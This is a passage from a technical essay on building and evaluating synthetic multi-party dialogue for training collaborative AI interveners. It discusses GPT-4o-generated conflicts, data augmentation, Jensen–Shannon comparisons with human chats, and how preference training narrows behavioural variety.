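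GPT-4o's conflict count is high enough to raise some doubt. The 5,762 conflicts come from 450 chats, nearly 13 per chat or about one for every two messages, while human annotators found one disagreement in every four or five chats. The two counts measure different things, because people can hold conflicting beliefs without objecting aloud. GPT-4o may also have reported some conflicts more than once, since *The Generative Friction Trilogy* (Nath, 2026) describes the stretches as sliding windows, which would overlap. Even so, unspoken conflict would have to be very common to explain a gap of nearly sixtyfold. In the Weights Task, pairs outnumber utterances, 4,299 to roughly 2,400.

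Asking for a fixed number of conflicts can help the model catch subtle ones. If it were allowed to answer "none", it might do so whenever a chat looks smooth, and miss doubts like Ben's in the invented exchange, which he dropped after one reply. But a model that must find three conflicts will produce three whether or not they exist. When all members of a group make the same mistake, GPT-4o has to invent a conflict or stretch the definition of one.

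### Swapping the cards

Nath and colleagues considered 6,238 pairs too few, because UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, has about 62,000. They made more with a program that changes the cards in the conversation, the description of the conflict and both interventions. It replaces vowels with other vowels, odd numbers with other odd numbers and even numbers with other even numbers. It does not change consonants or the letter I, which is usually a pronoun.

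In the invented exchange over E, T, 6 and 9, the E might become an A, the 6 a 4 and the 9 a 3. Ben wonders whether to turn the 3, because it could have a vowel behind it, and Ana replies that odd numbers don't matter. The correct answer changes from E and 9 to A and 3, but Ben has the same doubt and Ana makes the same mistake.

The size of the final dataset shows how many copies the program made:

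$$6{,}238\times(1+10)=68{,}618.$$

Each original pair therefore appears once unchanged and ten times with other cards. The pairs from human probing grow from 476 to 5,236, which is still 7.6 per cent of the total. In general, a kind of conflict that occurs in $n$ of $N$ pairs occurs afterwards in $11n$ of $11N$, so its share stays the same, and any kind that was missing before is still missing.

Because swapping shows the model the same argument about a 3, a 7 and a 9, the model is less likely to learn that the 7 is always the card to ask about, and more likely to learn that odd numbers matter. But the larger total exaggerates how much the model can learn about people's mistakes. For DPO, Nath and colleagues trained on 2,000 batches of 32 pairs, or 64,000 pairs. That is slightly less than one pass through the enlarged dataset, but about ten passes through the distinct conflicts it contains.

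### Writing whole dialogues

The Weights Task has only ten recordings, so setting aside even one or two for testing would have removed a large part of the human data. Nath and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write conversations among three participants that end when all three agree on the correct weights of the five blocks. In the same response, GPT-4o marked the frictive states and wrote six scored interventions for each. Pairing the lowest-scoring intervention with every higher-scoring one gives up to five pairs per frictive state. The total is 56,698 training pairs in the paper's main text and 56,689 in its appendix.

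To vary the conversations, they gave each participant a personality drawn from three of the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness. Each trait has five facets, such as assertiveness, anxiety or trust, which makes 15 possible descriptions of one participant and $15^3=3{,}375$ combinations for three. GPT-4o produced a usable dialogue for 3,362 of them. Many developers now do something similar to vary their dialogues, according to *DiscussLLM*.

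This number also overstates the variety. An anxious P1 with a trusting P2 and a modest P3 is the same group as a trusting P1 with a modest P2 and an anxious P3. Ignoring the order, there are only

$$\binom{15+3-1}{3}=680$$

different groups. GPT-4o wrote a new conversation each time, so the dialogues are not copies, but most of the groups appear several times. The two missing traits, conscientiousness and openness to experience, are arguably the ones that matter most for checking evidence and considering other explanations.

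The mix of personalities also affects how much friction the dialogues contain. Nath and colleagues count 5,928 cases of friction when the first participant is neurotic, 4,740 when the first participant is extraverted and 4,573 when the first participant is agreeable, although each trait makes up a third of the combinations. There is no reason to think that a third of the people in real groups are highly neurotic.

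The prompt gives GPT-4o the true weight of every block. GPT-4o has to make up the result of each weighing, and it could easily contradict itself without the true weights. The drawback is that it has to portray three people who don't know the weights when it does. The prompt also requires every group to succeed. This matches the Weights Task, where all ten human groups found the right weights, but in the card task the same instruction would leave out most of the groups that need help.

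The prompt makes the answer key more of a problem by allowing participants to weigh only two blocks at a time. In the short human excerpt it gives as an example, someone balances the red and green blocks together against the purple one. People need to combine blocks because a balance with one block on each side shows only whether one is heavier. A group that kept to the rule could learn that blue weighs the same as red, but not that green weighs 20 grams. Its simulated members could reach the right answer only by guessing, or because the writer already knew it.

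GPT-4o inserts its interventions into finished conversations, so the participants never respond to them. The synthetic dialogues share this limitation with the human transcripts.

### Letting the group respond

The role-play in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* removes that limitation. It starts from a human chat, or from the task instructions in the Weights Task, and each turn then goes as follows:

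1. GPT-4o, as the intervener, reads the conversation so far and describes the current frictive state.
2. It writes several possible interventions.
3. GPT-4o, now playing the whole group, writes a response to each of them, with one utterance per participant.
4. GPT-4o scores each intervention by how much it helped the group towards a solution.
5. The interventions with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair. The best one and the group's response to it join the conversation, and the next turn begins.

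The 400 card-task chats, at 15 turns each, give 6,000 pairs. According to *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, card swapping then raised the number to 68,618, with average scores of 8.03 and 3.96. Nath and colleagues report the same figures for the annotated chats, but one set of pairs can't have come from both methods. The pairs more likely came from annotation, because 68,618 is exactly 11 times 6,238 but about 11.44 times 6,000.

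Role-play is attractive because the score can depend on what an intervention leads to as well as on how it reads. Participants are told to take up an intervention "if relevant", so they can ignore or misunderstand it, as real people do. But the intervener speaks in every turn, so the model gets no examples where it should say nothing. If three participants and the intervener each speak once per turn, a quarter of all utterances are interventions.

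The conversation also continues only from the best intervention at each turn. This tends to filter out situations where a poor question has left the group confused or annoyed, which the trained model will have to deal with because it will sometimes ask poor questions itself.

A published sample from the role-play shows how weak a test of an intervention the group's reactions can be. The cards are 3, U, 8 and V. In the human part of the chat, the participants first choose U and 8, then realise that the 3 might have a vowel behind it, and settle on all three cards. The intervener nevertheless says they assume the rule applies only to U and 8, and asks whether odd numbers matter too. All four participants agree that they should check the 3, which they had already decided to do, and they keep the unnecessary 8. The intervention scored 10 out of 10, although the group's wrong answer had not changed.

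The participants may agree quickly partly because GPT-4o plays all of them in one call, as Nath specifies. This keeps the conversation coherent and avoids tripling the number of responses to generate, as separate calls would for a group of three. But when GPT-4o writes Giraffe's reply, it already has Zebra's views, so Giraffe has no need to ask.

*Is this the real life?* (2024) compares the two arrangements. In "script" mode, one model is given everyone's goals and writes the whole interaction. In "agents" mode, a separate model plays each participant, with its own private goals, and has to find out what the other wants. The paper concludes that models still fall short in "agents" mode, which is the more realistic setting. Convincing conversations in "script" mode are therefore poor evidence that a model can portray people who lack each other's information.

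Separate agents give the designer more control. *SPASM* (2026) proves that generation with a separate configuration for each speaker can reproduce anything one-shot generation can, by making the configurations identical. But it also notes that this doesn't make the data any better.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, tested this with counselling dialogues. They had some models write both sides of a conversation and others play the patient and the counsellor separately. They then measured how much a counsellor's turn helps to predict the patient's next level of distress, $Y_{t+1}$, once the current level $Y_t$ is known. With $X_t$ for the counsellor's strategy or emotion, this quantity is the conditional mutual information

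$$I(X_t;Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t).$$

Measured responsiveness can be above zero even if neither speaker is responding to the other. If the counsellor always becomes more encouraging towards the end and the patient always becomes more hopeful, each will predict the other. Gong and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling counsellor turns among moments at the same stage of a conversation and with the same level of distress, then subtracting the average result. Synthetic dialogues remained less responsive than human ones, whether the speakers were generated together or separately. The study covered emotional support conversations between two people, so its findings may not carry over fully to groups solving a puzzle, but they suggest that generating speakers separately is not enough to make them respond to each other.

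The agents' knowledge probably matters too. In the Weights Task, a designer can tell each agent only that the red block weighs 10 grams. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* does this when testing trained models, using a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini for each participant. Limiting knowledge is harder in the card task because its solution has been in textbooks for decades. A model has very likely learned it in training, and a prompt can't remove it. A designer can still give each agent a different first answer and a private reason for it.

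### How pipelines of 2026 differ

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models reason far better. A newer model would probably notice that the group in the sample had chosen an unnecessary card. But it would still produce as many conflicts as the prompt specified, so the procedure would still need to improve. The older data also remain in use, as Nath reuses the GPT-4o role-plays to train models that play the other participants.

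The biggest change is that some newer datasets include examples of staying silent as well as speaking. *ProACT* (2026) starts from real conversations among several people, including recorded meetings and GitHub discussions of software problems. Its annotation rule allows an intervention only when speaking at that moment would probably improve the group's work. A breakdown in the collaboration is not enough, because the group may already be dealing with it. *When2Speak* (2026) uses synthetic conversations among two to six people, but it also explicitly marks turns when the model should stay silent.

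Some pipelines also specify what will happen in a conversation before a model writes it. In *GroupMemBench* (2026), a program picks the author, recipients and topic of each message, and GPT-5 then writes the text. The program chooses among three patterns of group discussion in fixed proportions of 20, 60 and 20 per cent. The dataset is for testing memory, but a designer could use the same method to set how often people disagree. *Illusion of Alignment* specifies hidden disagreements in advance and gives each participant private goals and assumptions. A judge model then checks each dialogue. If one fails, the pipeline makes one more attempt before discarding it.

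*MultiTalk* (2026), which produces training data for speech models, still generates each dialogue in a single call. An earlier call plans the characters and the situation, and then the second call writes all 50 to 300 turns.

*LLMberjack* (2026) puts people back into the process. GPT-4.1 creates four speakers, two on each side of a debate, and writes a reply from each of them to every message, down to a fixed depth, which produces a tree of $1+4+16+64=85$ messages. Human annotators then choose a path through the tree and edit the messages into a natural conversation. They can drop an objection that nobody would raise at that point, or keep one that a model might have left out if it had written the dialogue from start to finish. Producing 60,000 pairs this way would take a lot of annotators' time, but the method could supply a smaller set in which people have decided where the disagreements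 belong.

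## Comparing synthetic dialogue with human dialogue

Generated dialogues can each look natural and still be wrong as a set, with twice as many questions as people ask or no disagreement at all. Developers therefore need to count behaviours across the whole set before they train on it. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Set aside some human dialogues before writing any prompts, and use them only for the comparison.
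2. Mix the human and synthetic dialogues, remove anything that shows which is which, and have the same annotators or the same judge model label every message under the same instructions.
3. Calculate the rate of each behaviour in each set, with an interval that shows how far it could vary by chance.
4. Compare the whole mix of behaviours with a single number, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
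5. Calculate the same number for two samples of human dialogue, as a baseline.

### Labelling and counting

The choice of judge can change how often a behaviour is counted more than whether the dialogue is human or simulated. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had five annotators and several judge models look for ten kinds of behaviour in the same 1,080 turns of human and simulated dialogue. The annotators found persistent disagreement in an average of 4.4 turns, while GPT-5.1 found it in none and Claude Opus 4 in 32.

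Even when the same judge labels both sets, its errors can distort the comparison, especially for rare behaviours. Suppose a judge correctly flags 90 per cent of disagreements and wrongly flags 2 per cent of all other messages. In human chats where 0.8 per cent of messages disagree, it will flag 2.7 per cent of messages. In a synthetic set with no disagreement, it will still flag 2 per cent, so a complete disappearance will look like a modest decline. Annotators should check a sample of the judge's labels from each set by hand.

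Human and synthetic dialogue sets can also record different things even when they are scored the same way. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, reserved 100 of the 500 card-task chats for testing and had groups of language-model agents replay them, with each agent starting from one participant's first answer. The same code scored people and agents. However, every agent had to give a final answer, while about a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the dataset keeps their last recorded selection. Between 24 and 57 per cent of the human groups ended in full agreement, depending on how the silent members are counted.

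Messages in one chat tend to resemble each other, so a 95 per cent confidence interval around a rate should come from resampling whole chats, a method called the bootstrap. With 50 chats, a program draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the rate. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results is the interval.

A set of fifty card-task chats, the number Nath and colleagues held out, contains about 1,400 messages. About 174 of those should contain probing, which is enough to detect a doubling of the probing rate. Only 11 would be expected to contain disagreement, and chance alone could easily put that count anywhere from 5 to 18, so a comparison might miss a synthetic set with half the human rate of disagreement.

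### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is awkward for comparing two datasets, because it becomes infinite if a behaviour occurs in one and never in the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

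With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no labels in common. If someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two sets, draws a message from it and reveals only the message's label, the divergence is the average amount of information the label gives about which set was chosen.

In the card-task chats, 12.4 per cent of messages are probing, 64.3 per cent are other deliberation and 23.3 per cent are neither. An invented synthetic set might have 25, 74 and 1 per cent. A behaviour with share $p$ in the human set, $q$ in the synthetic set and $m$ on average contributes $\tfrac12 p\log_2\frac{p}{m}+\tfrac12 q\log_2\frac{q}{m}$:

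| Kind of message | Human | Synthetic | Average | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 12.4% | 25% | 18.7% | 0.016 |
| Other deliberation | 64.3% | 74% | 69.15% | 0.002 |
| Remaining talk | 23.3% | 1% | 12.15% | 0.091 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.109 |

The total divergence is about 0.11 bits, and more than four fifths of it comes from the near-disappearance of the remaining talk. The doubling of probing adds very little. Rare behaviours add even less. A synthetic set that matched the human one except for having no disagreement would diverge from it by only about 0.004 bits. A low divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviours a developer cares about occur at the right rate, so the separate rates from step 3 are still necessary.

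As a baseline, two random samples from the same source, with $n$ messages each and $k$ kinds of message, differ by roughly $(k-1)/(4n\ln 2)$ bits if the messages are independent. With three kinds and 1,400 messages per sample, that is 0.0005 bits, so a difference of 0.11 bits is far beyond chance, even after some allowance for the similarity of messages within a chat. Two chats of 28 messages each would differ by about 0.026 bits, so the human samples in a baseline should be as large as the samples in the main comparison. *Beyond Individual Personas* (Liu, Khaziev and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline of this kind in its test of GroupPersona, a method for correcting the mix.

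Published figures also come on different scales. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out that the Jensen–Shannon function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root of the divergence. For the invented set, the square root would be 0.33 with base-2 logarithms, or 0.28 with the natural logarithms that SciPy uses by default. Divergences from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same formula and the same categories.

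### Why a better average score can hide a worse mix

Many developers check synthetic dialogue by having a judge model rate its quality. If behaviour $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the messages and has an average score $s_k$, the overall average is $\sum_k p_k s_k$. This average can rise because messages improve or because high-scoring behaviours become more common.

Suppose a judge gives probing messages 9 out of 10, other deliberation 7, and the remaining messages 3. The human mix then averages 6.3 and the invented synthetic mix 7.5, even though each kind of message scores the same in both. A set of only probing messages would average 9.

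Kamoi and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They took 300 extracts from real meetings and debates, had models write the next 30 turns, and had OpenAI's o4-mini rate the human and simulated continuations for consistency and collaborativeness. They also counted individual behaviours. The table gives their results for GPT-4.1 when it wrote one turn at a time, with an ordinary prompt and after fine-tuning (further training) on human conversations.

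| | People | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (1–10) | 5.2 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Collaborativeness (1–10) | 5.7 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Repetitions per 30 turns | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Redundant turns | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Evasive answers | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Turns with unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 scored far higher than people and never gave an evasive answer or left its intent unclear. People do both more than once in 30 turns, and a listener might then need to ask what they meant.

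A faithful synthetic set should match the average human score rather than aim for the highest one, but matching the average is not enough. The fine-tuned model matched people almost exactly on both ratings while repeating itself five times as often. In one sample, its speakers do little but say "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay" to one another. The averages can still match because too much of one fault can offset too little of another.

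### The Weights Task comparison

Nath and colleagues compared the two versions of their Weights Task data, one built on transcripts of the ten human groups and the other on dialogues written by GPT-4o. They took 500 samples of dialogue and intervention from each version. They used a small language model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

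| Average similarity | Dialogues | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Within the synthetic version | 0.870 | 0.524 |
| Within the human-transcript version | 0.610 | 0.385 |
| Between the two versions | 0.581 | 0.400 |

A little geometry makes these figures easier to read. If every embedding has length 1, then one minus the average similarity within a set is the average squared distance of its members from their common centre. This comes to 0.13 for the synthetic dialogues and 0.39 for the human ones, so by this measure the human dialogues are three times as spread out. The squared distance between the two centres is

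$$0.870+0.610-2\times0.581=0.318.$$

The synthetic dialogues are therefore more uniform, and they are also centred in a different place. For interventions, the same calculation gives only 0.109.

GPT-4o wrote the interventions for both the human transcripts and the synthetic dialogues, so the figures of 0.524 and 0.385 don't show how a model's interventions differ from people's. The interventions in the synthetic version may be more alike because GPT-4o responded to more uniform dialogues, though the prompts for the two versions also differed.

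Nath and colleagues also counted five features of the dialogues' wording: filler words, repetitions, punctuation, fragments that begin with a conjunction, and informal contractions. The human transcripts have more fillers and fragments, and the synthetic dialogues have denser punctuation. Some of this difference arises because the human dialogues are transcribed speech, while the synthetic ones were written as text from the start. It still affects training, because a model trained only on tidy dialogue will be used by people who say things like "um, so, but the green one".

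Some of the extra uniformity may come from the version of the task given to GPT-4o. Its conversations all end with the same five weights, whereas an extract from a human recording may come from the two later parts of the task. Length is a less likely explanation. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) notes that longer conversations look more alike when a program averages their sentence embeddings, but here the human extracts are longer, at 310 tokens (words or parts of words) against 228 for GPT-4o's conversations.

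That paper also shows that synthetic dialogues can be varied. Its generated German medical dialogues were about as varied as two collections of human ones, though the human dialogues were in English and covered other medical topics.

The comparison is good evidence that GPT-4o's dialogues lack variety, but the embeddings and filler counts don't measure how often the simulated participants probe or disagree. Two dialogues can use nearly the same words about the same blocks even when one group questions a weighing and the other accepts it. A developer who wants to know the mix of behaviours in the simulated dialogues would still have to label the messages.

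### Agreement in simulated groups

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, looked more directly at disagreement. They had eight models produce 4,400 chats among 2 to 32 participants, each with an assigned social role, on topics from everyday subjects to government surveillance. The simulated chats contained fewer words of disagreement and negation than human chats ($p < 0.0001$), as measured by a program that counts words by category. They were also more positive in tone, and each utterance was more similar to the one before.

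With 178,824 simulated utterances and 319,816 human ones, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the $p$-value shows little about the size of the difference. The human chats were also between two people, mostly crowdworkers making conversation, while many simulated chats involved larger groups and some were debates. Words are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. "Why not the 9?" contains a negation but is a probing question, and "I'd go with E and 9 instead" expresses disagreement without a negation.

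Shao's replay of the card-task chats is a better match because the humans and agents had the same task, group sizes and starting answers. Of the 45 human groups in which every participant spoke, 51.1 per cent ended in full agreement. For agents built on DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, the figure was 85.2 per cent in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6 per cent in its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Shao restricted the comparison to these 45 groups after seeing the results, but a comparison of submitted answers in 98 groups gave almost the same gaps, at 34 and 44 percentage points.

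The agents might have agreed because they recognised a famous puzzle and knew its answer. To test this, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern". Reasoning-mode groups still reached full agreement 98.7 per cent of the time, and 74 per cent of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer, so the agreement didn't depend on knowing the solution.

*DEBATE* (2025) found a similar pattern in discussions of opinions. On a scale of disagreement among four participants, the spread of views in public posts fell by 0.12 in human groups and by 0.24 in groups simulated by Llama 3.1 8B. The spread of private opinions fell by 0.11 in the human groups and by 0.33 in the simulated ones. Shao saw the opposite in a classroom discussion about the ethics of AI in hiring, where agents held on to their opinions more firmly than students did, but that test had only five groups.

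### Disputes and topics

Models don't always make simulated people too agreeable. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 human role-plays of a dispute between an online seller and a customer who had bought a jersey for a sick nephew with 250 disputes generated by each of four models. The simulated personalities and priorities were sampled to match those of the human participants. The models expressed more anger than the people did. Average anger over a conversation was 0.286 for people, while GPT-4.1 was 0.183 higher and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.367 higher. People also varied more from one dispute to the next.

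Kamoi and colleagues found a similar pattern in formal debates. GPT-4.1, writing one turn at a time, produced 1.40 cases of persistent disagreement per 30 turns, compared with 0.34 for people. The direction of the skew therefore depends on the setting. When a scenario requires conflict, a model may produce too much of it, so a developer can't correct the data by assuming that disagreement is always too rare.

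Kwon and colleagues also compared how disputants argued in human and simulated disputes, whether by appealing to interests, rights or power. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between two human disputes was 0.127. The average between a human and a simulated dispute differed from this baseline by 0.018 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 0.102 to 0.125 for the other models. For two groups of word categories, the human baselines were 0.179 and 0.128, and the differences ranged from 0.021 to 0.053.

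A small gap of this kind can be misleading, however. Suppose human dialogues vary around their centre with variance $\sigma^2$, synthetic ones vary with variance $\tau^2$, and the centres are a distance $d$ apart. The average squared distance is $2\sigma^2$ between two human dialogues and $\sigma^2+\tau^2+d^2$ between a human and a synthetic one. The two are equal whenever

$$\tau^2+d^2=\sigma^2.$$

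A model that wrote the same dialogue every time ($\tau=0$) could therefore have a gap of zero even if its mean differed from the human mean by a full human standard deviation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness, because it behaves much like a squared distance when differences are small. Claude's result is probably genuine, because its overall proportions of the strategies were also close to the human ones. In general, developers should report the variety within the synthetic set as well as its distance from the human set.

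The evidence on topics is weaker. Scantamburlo, Mezzanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Delta*, scored dialogues on a large set of themes and measured the difference between the strongest theme and the second strongest. The average difference was more than twice as large in dialogues by three small OpenAI models as in human texts, which would mean that the models stick more closely to one subject. But the difference was numerically small, and the human texts were scripts of the television series *Friends*, the works of Shakespeare and Reddit threads about ChatGPT, none of which resembles a group at work. Many of the models' prompts also specified the subject. People in the card task or the Weights Task have one subject too, so a strong focus on it is not a fault.

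### Where newer models come closer

Models trained to reason were closer to people on some of Bian and colleagues' measures. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner were less positive than the other models, and o3's tone did not differ significantly from one of the two human collections. The two models' successive utterances were also less alike, though still more alike than people's. But reasoning doesn't make simulated groups more human in every way, since Shao's agents agreed with each other even more often in reasoning mode than in chat mode.

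Newer general-purpose models were no closer to human dialogue on the ratings that Kamoi and colleagues collected. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored between 9.2 and 9.9 for consistency and collaborativeness, compared with 5.2 and 5.7 for human dialogue. Both were further from the human scores than GPT-4.1 when each model wrote one turn at a time.

Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki-Talkie*, compared human and model-generated comments on talk pages, where Wikipedia's editors discuss changes to articles. They gave four unnamed leading models real discussions in five languages, had them write the next comment, and sorted the human and generated comments into ten kinds of act. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the human and generated distributions of acts was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. The closest match, 0.085, came from showing a model 5 to 20 earlier comments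 by the editor it was imitating, which worked better than describing that editor.

The separate rates are more informative than the divergence. Questions and criticism occurred about as often in the generated comments as in the human ones. In the generated comments, negative acts were rarer by 2 to 10 percentage points, while requests were more common by up to 18 points and commitments by up to 11. Recent models may therefore ask about as many questions as people do but still disagree too little. A model assigned the labels, and its agreement with human judgement was good but not perfect. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.76 out of 1.

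Style is easier to imitate than behaviour. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), simulated participants played a board game with help from an AI assistant. Adding 14 example human utterances to their prompt raised their stylistic similarity to people from 0.88 to 0.97. The simulated participants still named exact board positions more often than people did, and less often wrote messages that did only one thing. The assistant became less likely to give the correct answer when people thought aloud, but more likely to when simulated participants did.

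## Why a large model changes the mix of behaviours

Synthetic dialogues can have the wrong mix of behaviours because of how developers trained the model, what the prompt asks for, or what the model knows about the characters while it writes. Each cause needs a different fix. A better prompt can fix a problem with the request, but it may do little about behaviour learned in training. Much of the evidence comes from stories, metaphors and single answers, so it applies to group conversation only by analogy.

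### Preference training and familiar answers

People tend to like what is familiar and easy to take in. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters bring this taste to their work, so a common response gets a slightly higher rating than an unusual one of the same quality. They call this typicality bias. Leaving out a term that is the same for every response in a context, they write the reward as

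$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+r_{\text{true}}(x,y).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The reference model's probability stands in for how typical the response is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

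When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises each reference probability to the power $\gamma$ and rescales the results to sum to one. When raters favour typical text, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and training shifts probability from rare responses to common ones.

Suppose the reference model gives 12 per cent to a probing question and 88 per cent to a statement, and the two are equally good. If $\alpha=\beta$, then $\gamma=2$, and the question's new share is

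$$\frac{0.12^2}{0.12^2+0.88^2}=\frac{0.0144}{0.7888}\approx 1.8\%.$$

The next table shows the results for other exponents. The starting shares are close to the human rates of probing and disagreement in the card-task chats.

| $\gamma$ | 12% becomes | 0.8% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.007% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.00005% |

To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models measured typicality. (A base model has learned to continue text but has had no training as an assistant.)

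This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity. If clear writing is also more typical, part of the estimated bias is a preference for real quality. We also can't use the estimate directly in the formula to predict how far probing will fall, because the estimate is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

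The formula also applies to individual responses, but a developer counts kinds of response. The 1.8 per cent figure is right for two single responses, or for two kinds that each contain the same number of equally likely wordings. Suppose instead that one stock question, "Are we all happy with E and 6?", accounts for the whole 12 per cent, while the 88 per cent is spread evenly over a hundred different statements. Squaring gives 0.0144 for the question and $100\times0.0088^2\approx0.0077$ for the statements combined, so the question's share rises from 12 to 65 per cent. Sharpening could therefore increase the total amount of probing while removing most of the questions about people's reasoning, because those vary with what somebody has just said.

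The evidence is mixed on whether preference training is the main cause of the loss of variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at successive stages of training Olmo 3, a model with seven billion parameters. One version, trained on step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and only another 4 per cent during DPO, a form of preference training. A version trained on broader data lost 38 per cent in the first stage and 23 per cent in the second. A third group of models skipped both stages, went straight to reinforcement learning and kept 93 per cent on average. Most of them were rewarded on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can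 check the answer and raters' preferences play no part.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a more even split for another model of the same size. The base model gave an average of 9.28 distinct answers out of ten to each question, the fine-tuned model 8.63 and the model after DPO 8.01. The paper calls DPO the main driver because the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group rose from 1.5 to 4 per cent after DPO. But fine-tuning and DPO reduced the average number of distinct answers by about the same amount.

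The strongest challenge comes from *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026), which found that base models already strongly favour some outputs. With a plain prompt, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", it compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its metaphors. Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on new comparisons. One example of a likely metaphor made it much more common, but one example of an unlikely metaphor, "Time is a sandwich", had no effect, and the model used it only after training on five to seven copies.

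These results suggest that later training mostly strengthens preferences a model already has. This agrees with the formula, in which the bias can only magnify what the reference model favours, but it also means a model can become repetitive without any preference training. None of these studies measured how often characters in a dialogue probe or disagree.

### One typical dialogue at a time

Even a model that can write varied dialogues can produce a uniform dataset if every prompt asks for just one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers five requests for a coffee joke with the same joke. A request for one item tends to produce the most likely one, so repeating the request tends to produce it again.

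Most card-task chats contain no disagreement, so a model asked 500 times for a typical chat could write 500 chats without any. Each chat would seem normal on its own, but the set would have lost all the disagreement in the human chats. It would also lack other behaviours that occur in only a minority of groups, such as a participant never typing anything.

Liu and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in conversations between users and assistants and in dialogues based on Reddit. They compared seven methods that write each conversation from its own persona, profile or prompt. All seven continued the same source conversations, but the lowest average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference data was still 0.234 across 12 attributes, such as the user's goal and persistence. Controlling the mix across the whole set reduced this to 0.177. Starting from real openings and giving each speaker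 a persona are therefore not enough to get the proportions right.

Changing the prompt can distinguish this cause from the previous one, because if training had removed the variety, a different prompt shouldn't bring it back. Zhang and colleagues tested this on dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to give money to a charity. When they asked the model for several possible replies with a probability for each, and then picked one, the simulated donations were closer to the amounts people gave. Some simulated participants also resisted or changed their minds. So the model could simulate less typical people, but it rarely did with an ordinary prompt.

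For stories, changing the prompt recovers only part of the lost variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) asked models for several different stories in one conversation. This produced more variety than asking for one story at a time, but less than the base models had. Both causes seem to be at work. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes after training can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested, stopping the model from reasoning before it answered, is a much weaker test than asking for variety.

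*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, for some models and datasets, the output is *more* varied than the data it is supposed to match. But varied wording can hide repeated ideas. In stories by the Olmo model trained on step-by-step reasoning, a measure of word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who counts only distinct words could mistake a training set of such stories for an unusually varied one.

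### The habits of an assistant

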